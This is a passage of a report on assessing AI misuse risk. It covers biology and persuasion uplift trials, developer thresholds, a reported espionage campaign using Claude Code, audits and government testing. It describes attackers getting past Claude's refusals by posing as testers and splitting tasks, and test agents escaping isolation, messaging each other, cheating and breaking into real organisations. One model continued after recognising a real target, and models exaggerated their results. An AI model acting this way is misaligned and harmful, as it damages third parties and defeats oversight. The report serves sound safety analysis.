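| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The cell-growing task came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8% and 55.3%. The difference on that task was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

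### Why nine successes settle so little

The result in the last row of the table is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If three more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79.

The standard error of such a ratio, on a logarithmic scale, shows where the uncertainty comes from:

> √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

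The 1/4 and 1/5 come from the numbers of successes and make up almost all of the total, so the numbers of participants hardly affect it. With a standard error of 0.65, the 95% interval runs from the observed ratio divided by about 3.6 to the ratio multiplied by about 3.6, or from 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts, which gives the slightly narrower interval in the table.

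The trial had so few successes because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have required about 75 people per group. Detecting a doubling of the rate they observed in the control group would take about 350 people per group. They calculated that if models had tripled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 17%, the trial would have missed the effect about one time in four.

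Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it does suggest that these models didn't typically triple a novice's chances on a single task.

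The AI group's advantage was clearer in partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

The participants' records show that the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies for assembling DNA. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells or careful handling look like.

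The trial doesn't show what a novice could do alone, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials. They also tested the tasks separately, so even the nine who completed the core sequence didn't carry out a project from start to finish.

### Do the results apply to 2026 models?

For most of the trial, the available models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end.

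Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on the DNA design task in ABC-Bench, so at least one of the weaknesses may have since shrunk. A novice with that model might get past the stage where many participants got stuck. The difficulty of hands-on work has changed less, so if the trial were repeated, more people might reach the later steps without a similar rise in the number who finish.

Users have probably become better at working with models too. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. For a 2026 model, the trial provides a useful baseline for novices without AI, but its upper limit of 2.62 is no longer very reassuring.

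### Why computer-based trials show larger effects

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the company Scale AI, SecureBio and others that produced a very different result in the same month. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the taxonomy of attackers.) Novices worked on written and programming tasks from eight sets of biology tests, and some spent up to 13 hours on a task.

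Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. Its 95% interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

| Test | Novices without models | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
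| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

The comparison with experts is weaker than it looks, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The trial was also small. Only ten people answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with programming experience did the longer tasks, usually one each.

The two trials used several of the same models, so better AI can't explain the difference. It probably comes from what each trial counted as success. Participants in the computer-based trial could succeed by copying a correct answer from the model, while those in the laboratory had to carry out the advice, often over several days, and one mistake could ruin the work.

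Other results from Zhang and colleagues support this explanation. Models working alone often did better than novices who used them, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A trial like this partly measures how much of the model's ability people manage to use. Models gave no advantage on only one test, a virology task where everyone received the most important scientific paper in advance. The researchers suspect that models would otherwise have helped participants find it.

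The two trials agree more than their main results suggest. In both, models helped people find information and plan, and in the laboratory trial this help mostly led to progress through intermediate steps. A computer-based trial is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model could help someone plan an attack, but the same gain may not apply to the laboratory work.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the novices with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and they conclude that safeguards barely hindered them. The finding is weak evidence for this, because some participants may never have triggered a safeguard, since the questions were about dual-use biology and didn't openly ask for a weapon.

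### Persuasion, where the test is close to the harm

Researchers can't let volunteers make a dangerous virus, but a persuasion trial can closely match the misuse, in NIST's terms, because an AI model can be allowed to try to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

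In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation in which either an AI model or a human tried to persuade them. Afterwards they rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

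| Comparison | AI's advantage in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI and ordinary people | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| AI and winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| AI and elite debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| AI and the debaters after coaching | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length, and the debaters after coaching | 0.0 | −1.7 to 1.6 |

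These intervals are much narrower than those from the laboratory trial because the conversations took about 14 minutes and all produced a score, while laboratory participants spent eight weeks on a task that most of them failed.

The last row suggests that AI won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. An interface could limit how much information the AI supplies, but someone running a propaganda campaign would have no reason to accept that limit.

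People might change their answers on a questionnaire without changing what they do, so the last experiment measured real donations. AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

The trial still differs from misuse in that participants had agreed to a conversation. They rated their opinions straight afterwards, so the ratings can't show whether the effect lasted. The AI also worked alone, so the results show how well it could replace a human persuader, not how much it would help one. Replacement may be the greater danger when a campaign can't afford thousands of skilled staff.

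Whether a developer runs such a trial depends on its list of hazards. The list in NIST's AI 800-1 leaves out harmful manipulation, so a company that followed only that document could overlook an ability that researchers can measure unusually well.

### How Anthropic decides without a current trial

No developer could repeat an eight-week laboratory trial for every new model, and even smaller trials have been rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used the internet, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to apply stricter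 protections to Claude Opus 4. But trials with groups that small can reliably detect only very large effects, and writing a plan doesn't test laboratory work.

NIST suggests that a developer without its own laboratory results can compare its model with one that has them. A model is probably too helpful if a weaker one has already proved so in the laboratory, and probably harmless if a stronger one has proved harmless. The 2025 laboratory trial supports neither conclusion for a new model, because it didn't show that the older models were dangerous, and the developer of a more capable model can't rely on their unclear result.

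Anthropic therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence for its two chemical and biological thresholds. CB-1 covers people with basic training making known weapons, and CB-2 covers well-funded teams making new ones. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the report published with the model about its tests and risks, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

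The evidence for CB-1 mainly concerns the quality of the models' help. According to *Section 2* of an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed the threshold because it could give "specific, actionable information" that was valuable even to experts. That doesn't prove a novice could use the information successfully, and the laboratory trial is a reason to doubt it. But treating the threshold as reached is sensible when the evidence is unclear, because a mistake would mean only some unnecessary safeguards.

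The judgement on CB-2 is harder. In the June 2026 system card *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Those two conclusions are compatible only because of how Anthropic defines CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company's policy used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it could determine whether a model meets CB-2, because a model that significantly helps an expert team might have met the older description but not the newer one.

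Anthropic also compares its models with each other. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states that the model does not exceed the company's most capable model, and the Opus 5 card makes a similar comparison with Fable 5. This follows NIST's logic, but any error in judging the stronger model carries over to the model compared with it. Two models with similar overall ability can also differ in their ability in biology.

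Anthropic needed new evidence when it released a more capable model in September. Its *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of the model, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in fields such as biology. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic used both automated tests and evaluations run by people, and again concluded that the model did not reach CB-2.

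The reviewers note that the company depends on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that they knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May.

A proper uplift study for CB-2 may not be possible. It would have to compare expert teams with and without the model, and the best comparison would be a team that included a world-leading specialist. If only a few such specialists exist, no trial could recruit the dozens or hundreds of teams that the sample-size formula requires. Anthropic could still run small studies with experts, but whether a model has reached CB-2 will probably remain a matter of judgement.

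## What real misuse and incidents show

Every test described so far imitates misuse. Once people are using a model, its developer can also see what some of them actually do with it. Under AI 800-1, developers use that record to forecast what the next model will make possible, check whether their earlier risk assessments proved correct, and interpret their test scores.

The last of these uses is a form of calibration. Suppose the invented company's two previous models found 20% and 45% of the planted flaws in its hospital test. Suppose also that police reports show gangs tried both models, got nowhere with the weaker one and broke into several clinics with the stronger one's help. A new model that scores 50% is then a clear concern, although the score would have meant little by itself. If a proxy model is widely used but nobody knows how well it works for criminals, NIST suggests extra tests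 of harmful or dual-use tasks in realistic conditions.

NIST suggests that developers collect this evidence by scanning for misuse with cheap automated tools and having people check what the tools flag. It also suggests that they share verified cases, in a standard format, with incident databases and one another. A developer that publishes its weights can ask the platforms that host the model to watch for misuse, but it will learn little about copies that people run on their own machines.

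### Why so little of this evidence is shared

In March 2026 NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on monitoring AI systems after release. It isn't guidance, but a collection of problems drawn from 87 papers and from three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

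They divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what large-scale effects it has. Misuse comes under security.

Anyone who wants to choose tests from real cases faces several problems. There is no settled definition of an "AI incident", and each public database has its own criteria for including one. A workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which would favour dramatic cases over common ones. Other participants didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

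Information is also split between companies. A developer may not know how people use its model inside another company's product unless that company shares the information, and the company's activity logs may contain personal data that it can't legally share. NIST leaves open how often to monitor systems, whether riskier ones need more monitoring, and how monitoring relates to auditing.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

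Much of the public evidence therefore comes from threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they have found on their own services. The most detailed case so far is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a handful of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence" according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

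Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers posed as security firm employees testing defences and split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choose targets | Very little | Chose the organisations |
| Research the targets | Mapped several organisations' systems at once | Gave the instruction to start |
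| Find and exploit flaws | Found flaws, then wrote and tested attacks | Approved the move to a real attack |
| Move through the network | Collected login details and tried them on other systems | Approved access to the most sensitive systems |
| Take data | Searched the data and sorted it by value | Approved what to take |
| Keep records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

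Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. By the formula behind NIST's 20% example, automating that share would allow five to ten times as many attacks. But Anthropic based its estimate on the number and speed of requests and on patterns of activity, which are weak evidence of how hard each task was. The attackers also had to check Claude's results because they were often exaggerated. Some of the login details it reported didn't work, and some of what it presented as important discoveries was public information.

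Readers can check very little of this account because Anthropic named no victims, didn't explain how it identified the group, and published no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own networks. It did notify the authorities and some of the affected organisations, so a few people outside the company could have checked parts of it.

The campaign also tested an earlier forecast. Anthropic had measured models' cyber abilities doubling in six months and expected them to keep improving, but it was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale. NIST asks for roughly this comparison. The comparison would have been more useful if Anthropic had published an estimate of expected misuse beforehand, because outsiders could then see how wrong the forecast was.

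### What the campaign implied for the cyber threat profile

The case is strong evidence for what NIST calls automation, because a few operators could pursue many targets at once. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results.

The evidence for accessibility, meaning that more people can attack at all, is weaker. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks like this. But this group was well resourced and had built its own software to coordinate many copies of Claude. A newcomer would have to build or obtain similar software. Attainment is also uncertain, since the attackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools and the report doesn't show that they succeeded more often than they would have without AI.

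A developer revising its profiles after this case should therefore probably start with how many attacks a state group can run. In the risk models of Murray and colleagues, by contrast, extra attacks per attacker were never the main cause of added harm. This campaign is a good reason to recheck those models, though a single campaign can't refute them.

The case also suggests changes to the tests:

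- A person could approve a few major decisions while the agent does everything else, as happened here. Tests of agents working entirely alone, or of people asking for advice, don't match this arrangement.
- Red teams could spread a harmful operation over many innocent-looking requests, to see whether the safeguards notice the pattern.
- Evaluators could count how often an agent falsely reports success. If a new model made fewer false reports, attackers would spend less time checking, and the model could be more dangerous even with the same hacking score.

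### Tests that reached real organisations

In the incidents disclosed in July 2026, models being tested attacked real organisations without being asked to. The larger incident began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a very difficult hacking benchmark, on several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was responsible for most of what followed.

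The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages, and began looking online for ways to pass the test. Some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

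Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already found the required answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring software also checked how they had found it. Other agents saw the messages and refused to take part.

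Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent leaving messages. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't know how significant those observations were, and the tests resumed after repairs. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

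Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The test environment belonged to Irregular, the outside testing company. It was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, although Anthropic had told the models that it wasn't. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

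The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that a target was real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued anyway. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** reasoned early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems.
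- **An unreleased research model** stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic warns against concluding too much from three uncontrolled cases. It considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how the models reached the internet, but it fits Opus 4.7's later behaviour less well.

### Would a list of misuse threats have led to the right tests?

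AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse. A developer who followed it would still have run much the same hacking tests, because criminals and spies would want the same abilities. The tests would have shown that the models could break into networks, but nothing would have prompted the developer to ask whether they might do so without being told to. NIST's advice on unauthorised access wouldn't have prompted that question either, because it is about people who might steal a model.

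Some hazard lists, such as the EU's, include loss of control. But listing a hazard makes little difference until someone designs a specific test for it. Anthropic had thresholds for misaligned AI and OpenAI had related research categories, and both companies still had incidents. For OpenAI, a useful test would have been to give agents an impossible task and see whether they stayed within their permissions. Anthropic mainly needed to check the environment's network connections, which is a basic precaution with or without a list of hazards.

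Incident databases may also separate these cases from misuse. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, attributes the Anthropic case to a malfunction. A developer who searched only for misuse could therefore miss a case that is relevant to a cyber threat profile. The incidents show what models can do against real organisations, which AISI's simulated networks can't fully replicate. Anthropic's models got in through basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords, and the two victims the company managed to reach hadn't noticed the breaches.

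### What incident evidence can't show

If those victims hadn't noticed, other victims of AI-assisted attacks may not have noticed either. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so its reports won't include attackers who use another company's model or run an open-weight model on their own computers. If a developer finds no record of misuse for a proxy model, the reason may be that nobody monitors it.

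The developer usually also writes the account, and may have reasons to play down a failure or to make its model sound powerful and its detection effective. Outside review helps, but the developer can limit it. OpenAI asked the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July, so their 91-page report couldn't independently assess the warning signs from May.

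A count of incidents also means little without the number of occasions on which one could have happened. Anthropic's review is a rare case where that number is public. Six of the 141,006 runs involved incidents, or about one in 23,500. This isn't a general rate of dangerous behaviour, because four of the six runs used the same test scenario and all six depended on the faulty setup.

There is usually no such figure for deliberate misuse. The catalogue Malpedia lists one of Anthropic's labels for malicious groups in its entry on *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and 37 for the company's September 2026 threat report. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or a report with a wider scope, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which.

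Rare disasters are the hardest case. Suppose the chance of a major biological attack is 1% a year, and a new model doubles it to 2%. The chance of seeing no attack in three years falls only from 97% to 94%, so three quiet years would look almost the same either way. In fact, if *p* is the yearly chance and the years are independent, the chance of three quiet years is:

> (1 − p)³

The chance of seeing no attack in three years doesn't fall to 5% until the annual probability of an attack, *p*, reaches about 63%, so three years without an attack can't rule out even a very high risk at the usual 95% confidence level. Developers can reasonably learn about common fraud by waiting for incidents, but for a threat like this they have to rely on tests and expert judgement. NIST therefore notes that severe chemical and biological risks may require highly effective safeguards from the first release.

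### How the incidents have changed testing

OpenAI has since built a test for the behaviour that caused its incident. It measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A test of the finished product could therefore give reassuring results even if the same model remained dangerous when used inside the company.

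OpenAI also requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. It estimates that its current monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved the monitor with hindsight, so the monitor may do worse on an incident that looks different. In training, OpenAI is increasingly rewarding models for recognising a broken task or stopping safely.

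Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review found possible internet access. The company plans to monitor test records continuously and to check outside suppliers' environments more rigorously. It thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly identified which systems were part of the test. Government testers have also tightened their procedures.

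These precautions can make tests less realistic, since a real attacker wouldn't limit where the model may go. Tests of whether a model behaves well can also be unreliable because a model may act differently when it concludes that nothing around it is real, as Mythos 5 illustrates. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect an evaluation, which is one reason to keep monitoring them after they pass.

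## How outsiders audit the choices and the results

Most of the evidence described so far comes from developers, or from researchers they chose to give access to. An audit lets someone else check that evidence by reading the developer's documents, testing the model, or verifying that staff followed the process they described. The table applies these three methods to the invented company with the hospital profile.

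| Check | Access needed | AI 800-1 records to ask for | What it might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | The developer's papers | The list of threat profiles, the reasons why they cover enough, and the tasks used to test each one | The gang profile has a test of finding flaws but none of moving through a defended network |
| Testing | The model, preferably without safeguards, and the tools used with it | The tasks for each profile and the written test method | With better tools, the model finds 60% of the planted flaws instead of the reported 50% |
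| Process check | Staff, internal messages and dated records | Every dated version of the same records | Someone deleted a profile after its test gave a worrying result |

A document review is the cheapest of these, but it relies on the developer's honesty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes two scandals from other industries. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its medicine Vioxx for five years. Independent testing of the cars could expose the first kind of deception, while the second is easier to expose with access to the company's own records.

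The records also determine whether an audit can examine the choice of threats. An auditor who receives only the list of tasks can repeat every one without learning which threats the company considered and dropped. It would therefore be sensible for auditors to ask for the rejected threat profiles as well as the accepted ones, since any selection looks complete when only the accepted ones are listed.

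### Scoring the developers' safety frameworks

Many developers publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can review those documents without permission. In December 2025, six staff members of SaferAI, the organisation behind the cyber risk models described earlier, scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

The assessors scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. With each of the 780 scores, they gave quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can find the exact judgement it disputes.

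Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the overall score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
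| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is useful for answering the objection that the criteria are impossible to meet, because a company can't easily call a practice unrealistic when a competitor already commits to it. The ceiling is highest for governance, probably because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI are still new.

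The risk identification row is the important one for the choice of threats. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has identified yet. They name familiar categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, but have no defined process for finding others.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The researchers wanted paired thresholds, so that if a model reaches a certain capability level, its safeguards must reach a matching level of effectiveness. They also wanted each company to explain why meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the remaining risk within the company's limit.

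Many frameworks are also vague about decisions. The company "may consider" an action such as pausing development, and it isn't clear who can veto a release. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer or similar role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without publishing a clear reason, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the changes were justified.

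The researchers acknowledge limits to their scores. They measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Some judgements were subjective. The criteria build on an earlier proposal, so a company that manages risk well in some other way could score badly. That proposal's lead author, Siméon Campos, also helped with the scoring. Several developers have since revised their frameworks, so the scores describe the policies of 2025.

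The larger limitation for an auditor is that a framework is a general policy. It may commit a developer to modeling threats carefully, but it won't list the profiles for a particular model. A high score on risk identification would be a reason to expect a good list, but someone would still have to read the list to judge it.

### STREAM and the reporting of test results

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to help outsiders judge whether a system card or similar report gives enough detail about a model's hazard tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, but the researchers think extending it to fields such as cybersecurity would be fairly easy.

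The standard has 28 questions in six groups. No test needs all of them, because some apply only to human markers and others only to automated ones.

1. **Threat relevance.** Which threat does the test concern, what result would show that the capability is present or absent, and what does a sample question look like?
2. **Construction and marking.** How many questions are there, who wrote the marking criteria, and how well do the markers agree with one another or with human experts?
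3. **Elicitation.** Which version of the model did the evaluators test, which safeguards were on, and how did they try to get its best performance?
4. **Performance.** What are the scores, how uncertain are they, and how do they change under other conditions?
5. **Baseline.** How did people do on the same test, or what other comparison is there?
6. **Interpretation.** What does the company conclude, and what result would have changed its mind?

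Under the last group of questions, a report should also state how long staff had to study the results before release, whether staff disagreed about them, and how well the company expects models to do in the near future. If staff had only a day to study the results, readers would have reason to doubt how much the tests influenced the release.

Existing reports often omit such details. According to McCaslin and colleagues, some claim that a model beats the human average without saying which humans, and others give no human comparison even where it matters. Some don't make clear whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or safeguards that an attacker might get around.

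Improving a test can make its results harder to compare. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols to require open-ended answers. The new version was harder and more realistic, but outsiders could not compare the score with published results unless they knew exactly what OpenAI had changed.

A company may have good reasons to withhold details of a weapons test. STREAM proposes that the company show the sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The public then has to trust the independent body, but no longer relies on the company alone.

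### A worked report entry

Suppose a company tests whether its new model can help with laboratory problems and reports only that "The model outperforms human experts at troubleshooting but remains below our level of concern." That sentence gives readers almost nothing to check. The table uses invented details throughout to show what a STREAM-style entry for the same test might contain.

| Group | Entry |
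|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The test concerns a trained biologist who gets stuck during an experiment. A score below 30% would rule out useful help. No score on this test alone would prove that the model is dangerous. An appendix gives one harmless question and the model's answer. |
| Construction and marking | There are 200 short-answer questions. Two biologists wrote each marking guide and a third checked it. An unmodified older model marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 94 of 100 sampled answers. |
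| Elicitation | Evaluators tested the release version with its filters off, after extra training to stop it refusing. It had a search tool. They chose its instructions using 50 separate questions. |
| Performance | The average over five runs was 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 68%. Without the search tool, the average was 51%. |
| Baseline | Twelve biologists with PhDs averaged 48%. They had internet access but no AI, six minutes per question, and a bonus for correct answers. |
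| Interpretation | The company cannot rule out useful help, so it will keep its stronger safeguards. It set the 30% limit before testing and expects its next model to exceed 75%. Staff had twelve days to study the results. One of four reviewers thought the questions were too easy. |

These details let a reader challenge the company's assessment. The model's lead over the biologists may be less impressive than it looks, because only twelve took part and six minutes may be too short for a hard problem. The search tool added 11 percentage points to the model's score, so an attacker with better tools might get more out of the model than the evaluators did. The score is also twice the limit for ruling out useful help, so if the company had called the risk low, it would have needed to show what other evidence it was relying on.

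Outsiders can later check the company's prediction for the next model. If the company expects 75% and the model scores 90%, its forecasts are too low, and its planned safeguards may come too late.

Readers can't tell from the entry whether this was the right test to run. STREAM includes a question about which threat each test concerns, but none about which threats have no test. A company could answer every question perfectly for laboratory troubleshooting without mentioning that it never tested whether the model could help someone obtain materials. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess the quality of reporting, so a bad test with a full description could score well.

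### Testing by the US government

Government testers can check more than readers of reports can, because they can test the model itself. When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

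The agreements allow testing before and after release. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and testing can happen in classified settings, so it can include weapons questions that no company could write or publish. These are much better conditions than most outside researchers get.

CAISI has continued testing models, but the public sees little of the results. In June, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect. They also said the White House had told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried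 by Hindustan Times).

The centre still wasn't publishing such research in early November. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings. Others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money.

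One public product appeared in October, the DualChem chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with the centre. It came with results for about 30 models, which answered roughly 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best model reached about 67%. FedScoop also reports that models usually answered questions even after recognising them as potentially dual-use. Researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

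Those results are useful for comparing models, but Scale produced them, and they don't replace a government assessment of a particular model. Such an assessment could show which safeguards were off, what the testers tried and whether the developer's conclusion held up. With more than 40 evaluations, the centre could probably also report how often its findings differed from the developers'. That would be among the best available evidence of whether developers' tests are reliable.

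The White House may also be limiting what other governments can find out. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* summarises a Politico report that the White House asked both companies not to share their newest models with the UK's AISI until the US government had tested them. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI has published much of the detailed evidence on agents and cyberattacks, so any delay in its access affects the public as well as the British government.

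### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

President Trump signed the new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models cross the threshold. NIST has only a consulting role.

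The order also includes a voluntary framework for developers. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building counts as covered. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

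In AI 800-1's terms, the order fixes the choice of threat in advance. The order covers cyberattacks but not chemical or biological weapons, so a model could be far more useful to a bioweapons team than any earlier model and still fall below the threshold. CAISI's agreements are broader but set no threshold.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out further gaps. Developers can decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. Government systems that hold sensitive details about models could also attract attackers. The government does have tools beyond the voluntary rules. For example, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

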